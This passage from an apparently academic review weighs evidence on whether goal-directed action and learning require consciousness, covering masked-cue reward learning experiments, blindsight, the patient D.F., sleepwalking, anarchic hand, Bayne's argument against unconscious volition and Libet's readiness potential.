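If a symbol starts at 0.1 and brings a win of 1, its value rises to 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.19. In the fitted model, this raises the chance of gambling on the symbol next time from about 53% to 55%. Even a symbol with the full value of 1 would lead to a gamble only about 75% of the time. This learning is slow, and Pessiglione and colleagues point out that people who could see the symbols would need only a trial or two. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the front of the brain, followed the calculated values.

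To check that people couldn't see the symbols, the researchers showed them two masked symbols, three seconds apart, and asked whether they noticed any difference. They answered correctly 48% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a fairer test than asking people to name a symbol, because glimpsing any fragment of it could help. However, the researchers left out two other people they had scanned, who could describe parts of the symbols, did better than chance on the awareness test and won unusually large amounts of money. Since these two learned a great deal from seeing fragments, a few faint glimpses might explain the modest winnings of the other 20.

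### Attention without awareness

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found the same effect with a different mask. An arrow pointing left or right appeared for 10 milliseconds above or below the centre of the screen. A black rectangle with a gap in the middle that fitted exactly around the arrow followed 30 milliseconds later. One direction meant a win and the other a loss, and people chose whether to accept the gamble. By the end, the 21 people in the analysis were accepting about 65% of gambles after the winning arrow and 40% after the losing one. Of the 21, 13 had clearly learned something.

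In a second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow and drew people's attention there. This time the 22 people in the analysis learned nothing. Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that people must attend to the cue in order to learn from it but need not be aware of it. If they are right, unconscious learning is not an automatic response to whatever reaches the eye. They admit, though, that the oval might instead have made the mask more effective.

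In both experiments, the researchers excluded the people who could tell the arrows apart, seven out of 50 altogether. This is the practice Shanks criticised. The awareness test also had only 100 trials, compared with 360 for learning.

### Measuring learning, and its absence

Researchers can use the score d′ to measure learning as well as awareness. In these tasks it is

d′ = z(rate of gambling after the winning cue) − z(rate of gambling after the losing cue),

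where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose someone gambles 70% of the time after the winning symbol and 50% after the losing one. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(50%) is 0, her d′ is 0.52. A more cautious person gambles 50% of the time after the winning symbol and 30% after the losing one. His d′ is 0 − (−0.52), also 0.52, so the two have learned equally well although she gambles more. Mastropasqua and Turatto's participants averaged 0.45 in the first experiment and −0.02 in the second.

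A d′ that is not significantly above zero can mean that people learned nothing, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect what they learned. To tell these apart, researchers can calculate a Bayes factor:

B = probability of the data if people learned ÷ probability of the data if they did not.

Suppose that learning would produce an average d′ of 0.7, and the observed average is 0.1. If the standard error is 0.5, the Bayes factor (B) is about 0.5, which is inconclusive. If the standard error is 0.2, B is about 0.01, so the data are roughly 80 times more probable if nobody learned. An ordinary significance test would not distinguish these results, because neither differs significantly from zero. By convention, a Bayes factor below about a third supports the absence of learning, one above 3 supports learning, and anything in between is inconclusive.

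The answer depends on how much learning the researcher expects. Published analyses usually allow for a range of possible effects, with small ones more likely than large ones, and the researcher has to say how wide the range is.

### Failures to repeat the result

Doubts about the 2008 result grew in 2018 with *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, in which Reber, Samimizad and Mormann varied how well people could see the cues. They added speckled noise to masked pictures of objects and adjusted it for each of 29 people. When people could just about identify the pictures, they gambled 87% of the time after winning pictures and 27% after losing ones. With more noise, the figures were 67% and 36%. With the most noise, they were 50% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance, even though more money was at stake on those trials.

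Reber and colleagues then fitted a straight line for each person, relating how much they learned to how well they could identify the pictures. The height of the line at zero identification estimates how much that person would learn from pictures they could not identify at all. These estimates averaged −0.09, so there was no sign of unconscious learning. But they varied a lot, and with 29 people the true average could be as high as about 0.3. The result counts against strong unconscious learning but does not rule out a weak effect.

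They also criticise the 2008 awareness test, which had 120 trials, while the learning task had 360. The statistical test for awareness was stricter than the one for learning. Their own experiment used 192 trials for both the awareness test and the learning task.

Most of the other failures come from teams that include the psychologist Lina Skora. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) used a more sensitive version of the 2008 task and found evidence that people did not learn. They suspected that the delay between the symbol and the outcome might have prevented learning. In a second experiment, they hid the symbols by showing a flashing pattern to the other eye, which let the symbol, the response and the reward overlap in time. They also replaced money with a reward that people don't have to learn to value.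 They again found evidence against learning.

Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, repeated the 2008 experiment with its original design. They planned to try again with better methods if the replication worked, but it didn't. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with evidence that unconscious learning was absent. This failure is the most direct evidence against the original finding, because a change of method can't explain it.

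In the other experiments, the team checked awareness on every trial. After each choice, people said whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical, and whether they had any confidence in that answer, even a hunch, or were purely guessing. If the answer was both correct and confident, the researchers treated the person as aware of the symbol and removed that trial.

In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022), Skora, Livermore and colleagues used this method while recording people's heartbeats. The heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win. This difference can appear before people's choices improve, so it might reveal learning that their choices do not. On trials where people had seen the symbol, the gap between heartbeats was about 23 milliseconds longer just after a loss than just after a win. When they hadn't seen it, the difference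 was about one millisecond, with a Bayes factor (B) of 0.16. The choices of the 27 people in the unaware analysis showed no learning either (d′ = 0.07, B = 0.27).

People's choices also showed no learning on trials where they saw the symbols (d′ = −0.08), and the Bayes factor of 0.95 was almost exactly neutral. Most participants had seen the symbols too rarely. The experiment therefore shows that seeing the symbols affected heart activity, but not that it affected learning.

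### Hidden cues that people have already learned

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people who learn what a symbol means while they can see it can later respond to it unconsciously. They trained people on symbols in plain view for 70 trials and then hid the same symbols behind masks. People learned the visible symbols very well, with an average d′ of 2.90, but once the symbols were hidden, d′ fell to −0.26, with a Bayes factor of 0.08. When the symbols had been hidden from the start, 25 people had an average d′ of 0.03 during learning, with a Bayes factor of 0.06.

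For these calculations, Skora and colleagues expected effects as large as those found with symbols that people could barely see. Expecting a large effect makes a result near zero count more strongly against learning. But they report that their conclusion about learning without awareness would hold for any expected effect size above 0.32. That range includes the original 2008 effect, which they put at about 0.7, but nobody has ruled out a true effect of 0.1.

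The participants were still trying to win, and they had some sort of strategy. After a win, they tended to repeat what they had just done, whichever symbol came next. The hidden symbols had no detectable influence on their goal or their strategy.

Seventy trials may be too few to make a response automatic. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, therefore trained people for 400 trials and tested whether hidden cues could trigger the resulting habits. Each of two brands of ice cream had two symbols, and people learned to take the ice cream when they saw one symbol and pass it up when they saw the other. By the end of training, they responded correctly 98 to 99% of the time.

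The researchers then announced which brand now earned points, so the old response was still right for some symbols but wrong for others. This is a version of outcome devaluation in which some outcomes also gained value. When people could see the symbols, habit clearly interfered with their choices. They were right 86% of the time when the old response still applied, but only 67% when they had to pass up something they had learned to take, and 54% when they had to take something they had learned to pass up.

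With the symbols hidden, the 75 people in the analysis showed no sign of these habits. They tended to pass when unsure, so they were right 56% of the time when passing was correct, whether or not passing was their old response. When taking was correct, they were right 46% of the time if it was also their old response and 44% if it wasn't. The Bayes factors for the two comparisons were 0.19 and 0.27, both in favour of no difference. The hidden symbols didn't trigger the response that would have earned points either.

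Habits can be unconscious in the sense that people act on them without thinking about what they are doing, yet people may still need to see the thing that sets the habit off. For example, a driver who brakes without noticing that they are braking has usually seen the red light. Höhmann and colleagues similarly distinguish awareness of a cue from awareness of carrying out the response.

### Whether masking weakens the signal

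A mask that removes awareness of a symbol also reduces the amount of information about it that reaches the rest of the brain. People may fail to learn from a hidden symbol because the signal is too weak, and the weak signal may also be why they are unaware of it. The same problem affects the experiment by Reber and colleagues, in which people became worse at identifying the pictures and at learning from them as the noise increased. This would happen if learning depended on awareness, but it would also happen if learning and awareness both depended on the strength of the signal.

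Reber and colleagues reply that they needed little noise because the masks already did much to hide the pictures, and that the objects in the noisy pictures are easy to recognise without a mask. They add that other researchers have found unconscious learning with even noisier images. Skora's teams argue that people have learned to associate one hidden stimulus with another under similar masks. Höhmann and colleagues also set each person's display time just below the point where that person began to see the symbol. Nearly everyone glimpsed a symbol occasionally, so the mask can hardly have wiped it out on all the other trials.

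These replies show that some information gets through the mask, but not that it is enough for learning from reward. Learning that two things go together may require less information than telling two symbols apart, remembering what each one led to and choosing an action accordingly. Höhmann and colleagues accept that they can't dismiss the objection. Masks may also differ in how much they disrupt processing. The symbols in the 2008 experiment appeared for at most 50 milliseconds, whereas those in the 2024 experiment were pale grey and stayed on screen for about a quarter of a second on average. The hidden coins that made people grip harder were familiar objects, which may be easier to recognise from a weak signal than a symbol learned that day.

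The strict awareness check may also hide some unconscious learning. If a symbol's unconscious influence feels to a participant like a hunch about its symmetry, the researchers remove the trial whenever the hunch is correct. They removed 17 to 19% of hidden trials this way. This makes a false claim of unconscious learning less likely, but it could discard some of the trials on which an unseen symbol had the most effect.

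A better experiment would compare two conditions in which people can tell the cues apart equally well when forced to choose, but report seeing them in only one. If people learned only from the cues they reported seeing, a weak signal could not explain their failure to learn from the others.

### Visible cues whose meaning goes unnoticed

Researchers can also leave the cue in plain view but make its connection with the reward hard to notice. This keeps the signal as strong as usual, but it tests for unconscious knowledge of the connection rather than unconscious perception of the cue.

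In the oldest experiments of this sort, people hear a tone before a puff of air to the eye and may learn to blink at the tone. The tone lasts until the puff in delay conditioning, while a silent gap separates them in trace conditioning. Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported in 1998 that people learned in delay conditioning whether or not they could describe how the tone and the puff were related, but only those who could describe the relation learned in trace conditioning. This suggests that awareness of the relation matters when the brain has to connect events separated in time.

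A gap might also explain why people fail to learn from hidden symbols, since a second or two usually passes between the symbol and the outcome, but people still failed in the 2021 experiment that removed the gap. The blinking result is in doubt too, since Shanks used it to illustrate regression to the mean. In 2011 Peter Lovibond and colleagues found that, even without a gap, people learned to distinguish a warning signal from a harmless one only if they were aware of the difference. In any case, the puff comes whether or not the person blinks, so the blinking experiments do not test whether people can learn unconsciously which action brings a reward.

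In a 1997 gambling experiment, Antoine Bechara and colleagues had people choose cards from four decks, two of which paid better in the long run. The participants began to favour the better decks before they could say which decks those were. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more thorough questions in 2004 and found that people who chose well generally knew which decks were better.

Some patients with damage to the temporal lobes cannot form lasting memories that they can report. In 2005, Peter Bayley and colleagues described two such patients who gradually learned to pick the right object from each of several pairs, though they couldn't describe the task afterwards. They could see the objects clearly on every trial. Their learning was also rigid, because they could no longer do the task when the researchers changed its form. In the experiment with heat on the hand, people also learned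 from something they could feel but did not understand.

An experiment at Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania provides stronger evidence that people can use a rule they cannot state. The 211 participants in the analysis memorised strings of letters and picked each one out of a pair a few seconds later. The order of the letters in each string followed one of two complicated sets of rules, but nobody told the participants about them. Correct answers earned points and a pleasant picture if the string followed one set of rules, but nothing if it followed the other. In a later test, participants chose which of two new strings was more likely to bring a reward. After each choice, they said whether they had guessed, gone by intuition or a feeling of familiarity, or used a rule or a memory.

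When people reported going by intuition or familiarity, they chose the rewarded kind of string more often than chance. They apparently knew something about the rules without knowing what it was. But they could see the letters, and they consciously felt that one string was the better choice. Their unconscious knowledge seems to have influenced their choices through that feeling. This fits the view that feeling connects what an agent has learned with what it chooses. It doesn't show that the feeling is necessary, because it might only accompany a process that would have produced the same choice without it.

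### How far the failures reach

Skora and colleagues suggest that consciousness may be necessary for adaptive behaviour that involves selecting an action. To learn from a symbol, the brain has to link it to a choice and then to an outcome, across several seconds and between distant brain regions. According to some theories, unconscious activity is too local and too brief to make these links.

That would be an argument about access consciousness. Its claim is that information about the symbol has to reach the systems for memory and choice, which hardly anyone in the dispute over agency denies. In a healthy person, information that spreads this widely is normally felt as well, so the experiments can't show whether it would have the same effects in a creature that felt nothing.

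The failures are even weaker evidence about sentience in the narrow sense. People couldn't see a small symbol, but seeing it would have felt neither good nor bad. They could see whether they had won or lost, and presumably they were pleased to win. To test whether learning requires felt reward, an experiment would have to hide how good the outcome is and leave the cue visible. The morphine study, which had five participants, came closer to doing that than any of these experiments did.

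The safest conclusion is that people learn very little, and possibly nothing, about which action is rewarded from symbols they can't see. The registered replication deserves particular weight, and the other failures mostly agree with it, but Skora worked on five of the six papers, so more independent teams should test this. It remains uncertain whether the poor learning is caused by the lack of awareness or by the weak signal that comes with it.

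The most direct human evidence for Delon and colleagues' claim about learning has not held up, which weakens their argument. They could rely on the letter-string experiments instead, but people in those experiments were unaware only of a rule. Their opponents can't conclude from these failures that learning always requires consciousness, either. That claim would have to hold for nervous systems unlike those of awake, healthy adults, and reports of learning in spinal cords cut off from the brain test it more directly than any experiment with masked symbols.

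## Whether unconsciously guided acts are the agent's own

The hidden symbols in those experiments had little or no effect on what people chose. Brain damage and disturbed sleep can produce much more dramatic behaviour, apparently without awareness. One man drove 23 kilometres while sleepwalking. Some people with brain damage have had to hold down one of their own hands because it kept reaching for things they didn't want.

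Cases like these are evidence of agency without consciousness only if the person is the one acting. Many brain processes are directed at something like a goal, but most of them aren't things the person does. In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) gives the example of a walk on a beach. Deciding to take the walk is something you do, which philosophers call a personal-level event. The calculations that steer your feet between the boulders are subpersonal, meaning they happen in a part of you.

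### What blindsight patients can do

People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, report being blind in the matching part of the visual field. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of this area on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he has no vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

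Yet some of these patients often answer correctly when experimenters make them guess about things in the blind area. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips describes a patient called DB, who distinguished lines at different angles, and X's from O's. He also describes GY, who can distinguish emotional expressions and directions of movement, and who in some conditions makes hardly any mistakes about direction. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, adds that patients can shape a hand to fit an object they say they cannot see.

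Blindsight patients rarely use information from the blind area of their vision unless somebody asks them to. Anthony Marcel wrote in 1986 that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block treats the example as poetic licence, since patients probably can't perceive shapes well enough to pick out a glass, but many researchers accept the general claim. The information is flexible in one way, because a patient can express it by speaking, pressing a button or placing a bet, but it doesn't seem to prompt patients to do anything new.

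There may be exceptions. Patient TN, who has this damage on both sides of the brain, walked unaided down a corridor and avoided the obstacles. Petra Stoerig also found that her patients detected things in the blind area just as well without a cue for when to respond.

### Whether blindsight is unconscious

Phillips argues that blindsight patients do see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing. This is an extreme form of the criterion problem. Suppose the strength of GY's visual signal varies from moment to moment, and a flash raises it by two standard deviations on average. If he says "yes" only when the signal is three standard deviations above its usual level, he will report about 16% of the flashes. But if he has to say which of two intervals contained the flash, he can choose the one with the stronger signal, and he will be right about 92% of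 the time. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY was about this cautious when he had to say whether anything was there, but showed almost no bias when he had to choose between intervals.

If Phillips is right, patients should report seeing things more often when something lowers their standard for saying so, and there is evidence that they do. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white patch in GY's blind area and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly ever pressed it. When they told him instead to press it if he was "aware of" something, he responded across large parts of the same area. In another experiment, GY knew where black circles would appear. He chose the right interval on 97 to 98% of trials at two locations, reported awareness on more than 60% of them, and said that he was "seeing a lot".

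Phillips gives the same explanation for patients' failure to act. People reach for a glass only if they think it is there, so someone too cautious to say that something is there will probably be too cautious to reach for it. He also doubts that spontaneous action is a good sign of consciousness, since we hear the hum of a computer fan without doing anything about it.

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) asked the same question in a study of a patient, GR. Supporters of their approach say a graded scale reveals faint awareness that rises and falls with accuracy.

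Michel and Lau give the most detailed reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* They rely on an experiment in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues made things harder to see on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. GY reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side but only 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so the difference wasn't simply due to timidity. But his bets there were less closely related to whether each answer was right, as if he knew that he did well overall but couldn't tell when.

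Phillips replies that equal scores don't require similar vision. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp. Similarly, GY's vision on the blind side may be so different that he applies a stricter standard to it. Michel and Lau find this unconvincing because GY's reports also change within the blind area, for instance when the contrast or location of a stimulus changes, without a matching change in performance. People don't normally adjust their standards that quickly.

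They also point out that a vague awareness that something happened can't explain how someone knows which way a line was tilted. In a study by Chiara Mazzi and colleagues, a patient reported awareness on more than half the trials but did no better than chance on four of five tasks. So the reports Phillips relies on may have little to do with the information patients use when they guess.

Michel and Lau disagree with Phillips about what it means for a signal to fall below someone's standard. Michel and Lau think that the visual system may have a threshold separate from the person's standard for answering. Nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but we don't have faint experiences of elephants when this happens. Visual signals below that threshold could still guide a patient's guess without producing any experience. Phillips considers the separate threshold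 unnecessary, because one faint conscious signal and a strict standard for answering would explain the same answers. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, Phillips (2021) argues more generally that scientists should start by assuming that all perception is conscious.

Brogaard and Gatzia, in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, answer that having the patient choose between two intervals removes the effect of the patient's standard. But this only gives an unbiased measure of how well GY can detect something. The evidence that he is unaware of it still comes from his reports, which Phillips thinks are biased. Brogaard and Gatzia's other claim, that the awareness patients do report isn't visual, helps their case more.

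GY's results with matched performance are difficult for Phillips to explain, but they come from one man who had lived with the injury since childhood. The outcome of this dispute matters less for agency than one might expect, because GY hears the question, agrees to guess and knows that he is pressing a button. His goal is conscious and the act is his own, even if he is not conscious of what he is guessing about.

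### A card and a slot

A patient called D.F. could do something similar without guessing. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the parts of her visual cortex needed for recognising shapes, though she could still see colours and textures. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues published an experiment in which she sat in front of a slot that could be set at any angle. She did badly when asked to report the angle, even by holding up a card to match it. But when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned the card to the correct angle, and her hand began to rotate well before it reached the slot.

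Goodale and Milner concluded that vision for recognising things and vision for guiding movement use different pathways. The pathway for guiding movement, called the dorsal stream, runs from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, say that this stream generally guides routine and habitual actions and that its output is inaccessible to consciousness.

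D.F.'s hand could adjust to any angle the experimenters chose, but she could do little else with the information. In later experiments, she couldn't reliably fit a T-shaped object into a T-shaped slot. When she had to wait two seconds after an object disappeared before pretending to pick it up, her fingers no longer opened to match its size. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that her grasp stopped matching objects when she couldn't feel them at the end of the movement, so touch may have been helping her. Goodale's group disputes that interpretation.

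D.F. knew that she was posting a card and did it because someone had asked her to. The angle of the slot, which she couldn't report, affected how she carried out the action. Her case is good evidence that people can control a movement using information they can't report, but it isn't an example of an unconscious goal.

### Sleepwalkers and absent-minded drivers

Sleepwalking seems more promising, because sleepwalkers appear to be unaware of the whole activity. King and Carruthers describe the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who fell asleep one night in May 1987, got up, dressed and drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home. He attacked his father-in-law and repeatedly stabbed his mother-in-law, then drove to a police station and said that he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice the severe wounds on his own hands only at that point. He got on well with the couple and had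 a history of disturbed sleep. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

Parks must have adjusted his steering to the road, so his behaviour was flexible in some respects. But neither his affection for his wife's parents nor his injuries stopped him. This may be because, in brain recordings from other sleepwalkers, pathways involved in movement are active while most of the cortex, including areas needed for making decisions, is shut down. The amygdala may still react to simple signs of threat, but most of the system for evaluating things is inactive.

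King and Carruthers think Parks wasn't responsible because his values and his capacity for making decisions played no part in what he did. They don't think his lack of awareness was enough to excuse him, since other unconscious processes do draw on a person's values. It is also hard to be sure that sleepwalkers feel nothing, since Parks remembered parts of the night and many sleepwalkers recall dreamlike experiences.

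Some people with epilepsy continue what they are doing during a seizure. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who went on walking, driving or playing the piano mechanically, supposedly without consciousness. Searle infers that consciousness helps make behaviour flexible and creative, since the patients lose consciousness and these qualities together. Block objects that the inference confuses two kinds of consciousness, experience and access to information. During a seizure, information no longer reaches the systems for reasoning and planning, and this loss of access could explain the mechanical behaviour whether or not experience normally contributes anything.

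Absent-minded driving is much less like sleepwalking than it seems. The philosopher David Armstrong described a long-distance truck driver who suddenly "comes to" and can't remember the last stretch of road. The driver has kept to the lane and followed the bends, and would presumably have braked for a child in the road. He might also have missed a turning that he doesn't usually take. His case is weak evidence of unconscious action, because the only sign that he was unaware is that he can't remember, and he may have experienced the road but forgotten it almost immediately.

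### The anarchic hand

Damage to the middle of the frontal lobes or to the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, can cause one hand to act against the person's wishes. Bayne describes patients whose hand grasped a doorknob, lifted a cup of tea they knew was too hot to drink, or seized the steering wheel while they were driving. Patients often use their other hand to restrain it. One patient said the hand "will not do what I want it to do".

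An anarchic hand makes well-organised movements, such as turning a knob or bringing a cup to the lips, so something in the brain must represent what it is doing. But nearby objects trigger these movements regardless of what the patient knows or wants. Bayne compares this with ordinary weakness of will. Someone who has given up sugar may still reach for a doughnut at a party, but will stop on hearing that it is poisonous or that anyone who resists will get a million dollars. As far as Bayne knows, neither announcement would stop an anarchic hand.

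His comparison is close to a test of outcome devaluation. The scalding tea has lost its value for the patient, yet her hand continues to bring it to her lips. If the hand generally behaves this way, its movements are more like habits than goal-directed actions. But nobody seems to have tested a hand systematically, for example by checking whether it stops picking up a food that the patient has eaten until she is full.

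Patients experience the hand's movements roughly as they would experience someone else's. They see or feel the hand move and infer what it is doing. So if the representation that guides the hand were a volition, it would be unconscious. Bayne denies that it is a volition, because it arises in response to an object, such as a cup or a doorknob, and is cut off from the patient's beliefs and intentions.

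### Bayne's argument that volition must be conscious

Bayne generalises this into an argument. A volition, as he uses the word, is a representation that starts and guides an action. You can intend to visit your mother next week even while you are asleep, but a volition exists only while it is actively influencing what you think or do. A conscious volition comes with a feeling of acting, though this is usually in the background. The argument has three premises:

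1. Volitions belong to the personal level.
2. Anything at the personal level must be able to contribute to central coordinating agency, the process that brings an agent's judgements, intentions and desires together to control what the agent does.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to this process.
4. So there cannot be unconscious volitions.

If this is right, any agent with volitions has experiences, although, as with Searle's principle, they need not feel good or bad.

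Bayne takes the first premise to be self-evident. It is reasonable if volition is understood as more than the guidance of behaviour. The angle of D.F.'s card and the movements of an anarchic hand don't require volition in this sense, so they don't count against Bayne.

The second premise comes from an idea of Phillips's. Bayne notes that the other common way of defining the personal level appeals to consciousness, which would make the argument circular. "Able to contribute" is ambiguous, however. An unconscious urge might be able to contribute in the sense that it would if it became conscious. It would then satisfy the second premise while still unconscious, and the conclusion would not follow. Bayne could answer that volitions, unlike beliefs, must be contributing now. The conclusion would then follow, but the argument would depend on the stronger claim that a volition must actually be in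 contact with the rest of the agent's mind.

King and Carruthers, replying to the philosopher Neil Levy, doubt that consciousness is needed for this contact. Levy thinks we are responsible only for what we do with information we are conscious of. He imagines a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends, yet chooses to wear the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date affects what she does, but Levy doesn't think it is available to her as a person.

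King and Carruthers suggest a different explanation. While we concentrate on one thing, a network in the brain compares other sights, sounds and memories with our goals and values, and can redirect our attention. This is how people notice their own name in a conversation across a noisy room. Perhaps the woman's brain registered the anniversary, but it didn't matter enough to her to interrupt her plans. If so, her husband could fairly say that she didn't care enough, because the unconscious process, unlike digestion, would reflect what she values.

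They admit that we usually can't tell which beliefs were active in cases like this. The network only determines what reaches consciousness, so Bayne could say that it contributes to central coordination indirectly, whereas a volition must do so directly. But he would need to explain why a process that already responds to someone's goals and values could never also start an action.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which Bayne supports mainly by analogy with perception. Unconscious information can speed up or slow down our responses, but it normally has to become conscious before we can reason with it or weigh it against our other aims. The failures to learn from hidden cues fit this pattern, as does the passivity of blindsight patients.

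Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that an action in the full sense must be under the control of the conscious self. A good decision requires someone to think of the options, predict their consequences, judge how likely and desirable those are, and combine the results. He thinks unconscious processes can do this only in simple cases, because each works with a limited range of information and tends to follow associations.

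Blindsight could be a counterexample to the third premise. Phillips points out that patients use what they detect to choose voluntarily which button to press. If their vision is unconscious, an unconscious representation seems to contribute to what the whole person does. The premise survives if Phillips is right that patients such as GY have faintly conscious vision. Otherwise, Bayne would need to show that guessing in response to a question is too limited to count as central coordination.

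### Acts that people hardly notice

People also pace around a room, doodle or drum their fingers while thinking of something else. Bayne accepts that these movements are their own, although it would be convenient for him to deny it. Someone pacing would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner, so the pacing is sensitive to what they know and want. He suggests that they are faintly aware of the pacing throughout, although their attention is elsewhere.

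Bayne says something similar about experts. A beginner at the piano thinks about individual fingers, while a professional thinks about whole phrases. On his account, the professional's volitions are as conscious as the beginner's but cover larger units of action, so the finger movements no longer need their own volitions. Unlike patients with an anarchic hand, experts can also usually say what they are doing without watching themselves.

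This is plausible for the pianist. For pacing and doodling, though, Bayne's view requires an experience that people don't attend to and often can't remember. Someone who thinks the pacing was unconscious would expect the same reports. Bayne says we can detect the background feeling of acting by introspection, but looking for the feeling may produce it.

### Decisions that seem to start before awareness

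Some philosophers believe there is direct evidence of unconscious volitions. In the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note when they first became aware of the urge or decision to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. People reported becoming aware only about 200 milliseconds before moving. If the readiness potential is the decision, it was unconscious for about a third of a second.

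David Rosenthal interprets Libet's results using his theory that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. The volition comes first and the thought may follow, so he concludes that any volition could in principle have remained unconscious. Alfred Mele also believes that an intention to act now can be unconscious, and argues that accepting this removes the threat the results seem to pose to free will.

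But the readiness potential may not be a decision. As Mele notes, it might reflect only an urge that people sometimes ignore. Researchers can't see it on a single trial, so they line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them. They therefore don't know how often similar activity occurs without a movement following.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues go further, proposing that when people have no particular reason to move at one moment instead of another, they may move whenever random drifts in brain activity cross a threshold. Recordings aligned to those crossings will show a gradual rise on average, even if there was no decision when the rise began. Bayne finds this convincing. If he is right, Libet didn't discover unconscious volitions, though they may still exist.

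Bayne's reply to Rosenthal's theory of consciousness is less satisfying. He points out that scientific versions of the theory usually concern relations between subpersonal states, not thoughts that a person has, so they don't automatically imply that volitions can be unconscious. But if consciousness consists in a relation between two brain states, we need a reason to think that the state guiding an action could never occur without the other, and the theory doesn't give one.

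Carruthers holds an even more radical view than Mele and Rosenthal. In a 2007 paper, he argued that our conscious thoughts about what to do are never themselves decisions. Suppose you say silently to yourself, "I'll leave now." On his account, this leads to action only if other processes, which you aren't conscious of, interpret the sentence as a commitment and make you want to stick to it, so the decision is made in those processes. Bayne adds that, strictly speaking, Carruthers claims only that human minds aren't built for conscious volition, not that it is impossible.

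Carruthers and Bayne agree that consciousness makes information widely available, but draw opposite conclusions about volition. Bayne thinks an unconscious event is too isolated to be the agent's decision, while Carruthers thinks the conscious event is too far from the action to be the decision. A defender of Bayne could reply that a decision needn't produce an action by itself, just as a spark needs oxygen to light a fire.

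### Super-blindsight

Even if Bayne's third premise is true of people, it may not be true of every possible agent. Block imagines a blindsight patient who has learned to guess without waiting for a question. The knowledge that there is an X on his blind side simply comes to him, and he can talk about it, reason from it and act on it, but the patient says that it isn't like seeing. Block calls this super-blindsight and doesn't claim that anyone has it.

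If super-blindsight is possible, an unfelt visual state can make its content available for reasoning and action. Block created the example to show that access could occur without experience, but *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) denies that it is such a case. The paper suggests defining access consciousness as being reflectively conscious of an experience. This definition rules out access without experience only by making experience part of what "access" means.

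Another objection is that we might not believe the patient when he says he cannot see. If he could read out a page on his blind side and describe the typeface, we would suspect that he could see it after all. But Block's patient only needs to know that an X is there, which is easier to imagine as a thought without an image.

In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, Block counts a representation as access conscious only if it is available for "rational" control of action, which excludes the guesses of ordinary blindsight patients. He admits that he chose this definition partly because he wanted access to match experience as closely as possible. It is therefore unsurprising that access and experience usually occur together in people, and this doesn't prove that they must.

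Even if super-blindsight is possible, it does not show that experience does nothing in us. Block compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, a machine that calculates using pressure and flow. An electrical computer could do the same calculations without water, but the hydraulic one could not. Perhaps human brains similarly need experience to make information widely available, while some other kind of system would not. Block thinks we know too little about experience to say whether anything else could take its place.

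Bayne himself distinguishes what volition requires by its nature from what it requires in a particular kind of mind. His conclusion is about the nature of volition, but nearly all the evidence for his third premise comes from human brains. That evidence supports the claim that consciousness is biologically necessary for people to coordinate their actions, but it doesn't establish that an agent without consciousness is impossible.

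Super-blindsight is a limited reply to Bayne because the patient's decision to act on what he knows may be conscious, even though his vision is unfelt. A closer parallel would be a woman whose anarchic hand came to move in line with everything she believed and wanted, though she still had no feeling of moving it. It might pick up an umbrella on wet days, put it back if she heard that the rain had stopped, and leave a cup alone while the tea was too hot.

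Bayne's reasons for denying that the real hand's movements are the patient's own would not apply to this hand, because it is fully integrated with her beliefs and aims. He could object that she would still have to watch the hand to find out what it was doing, whereas people normally know what they are doing without looking. But suppose that this knowledge also comes to her, as the knowledge of the X comes to Block's patient. Then she lacks only the feeling of acting. Someone could insist that the movements aren't hers without that feeling, but this would be a new claim. Bayne argued that volition needs consciousness because it needs coordination, and her hand is already coordinated with the rest of her.

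## Whether goal-directed behaviour came before feeling in evolution

Evolution might provide real cases of agency without experience, whereas imagining a hand that moves without any feeling of acting can show at most that such agency is conceivable. If some ancestor of today's sentient animals acted flexibly on representations of goals before any member of its lineage had felt good or bad, sentience could not be biologically necessary for goal-directed behaviour, at least in animals like that ancestor. Delon and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that flexible behaviour often "preempts" sentience, but they offer no sequence of events or dates.

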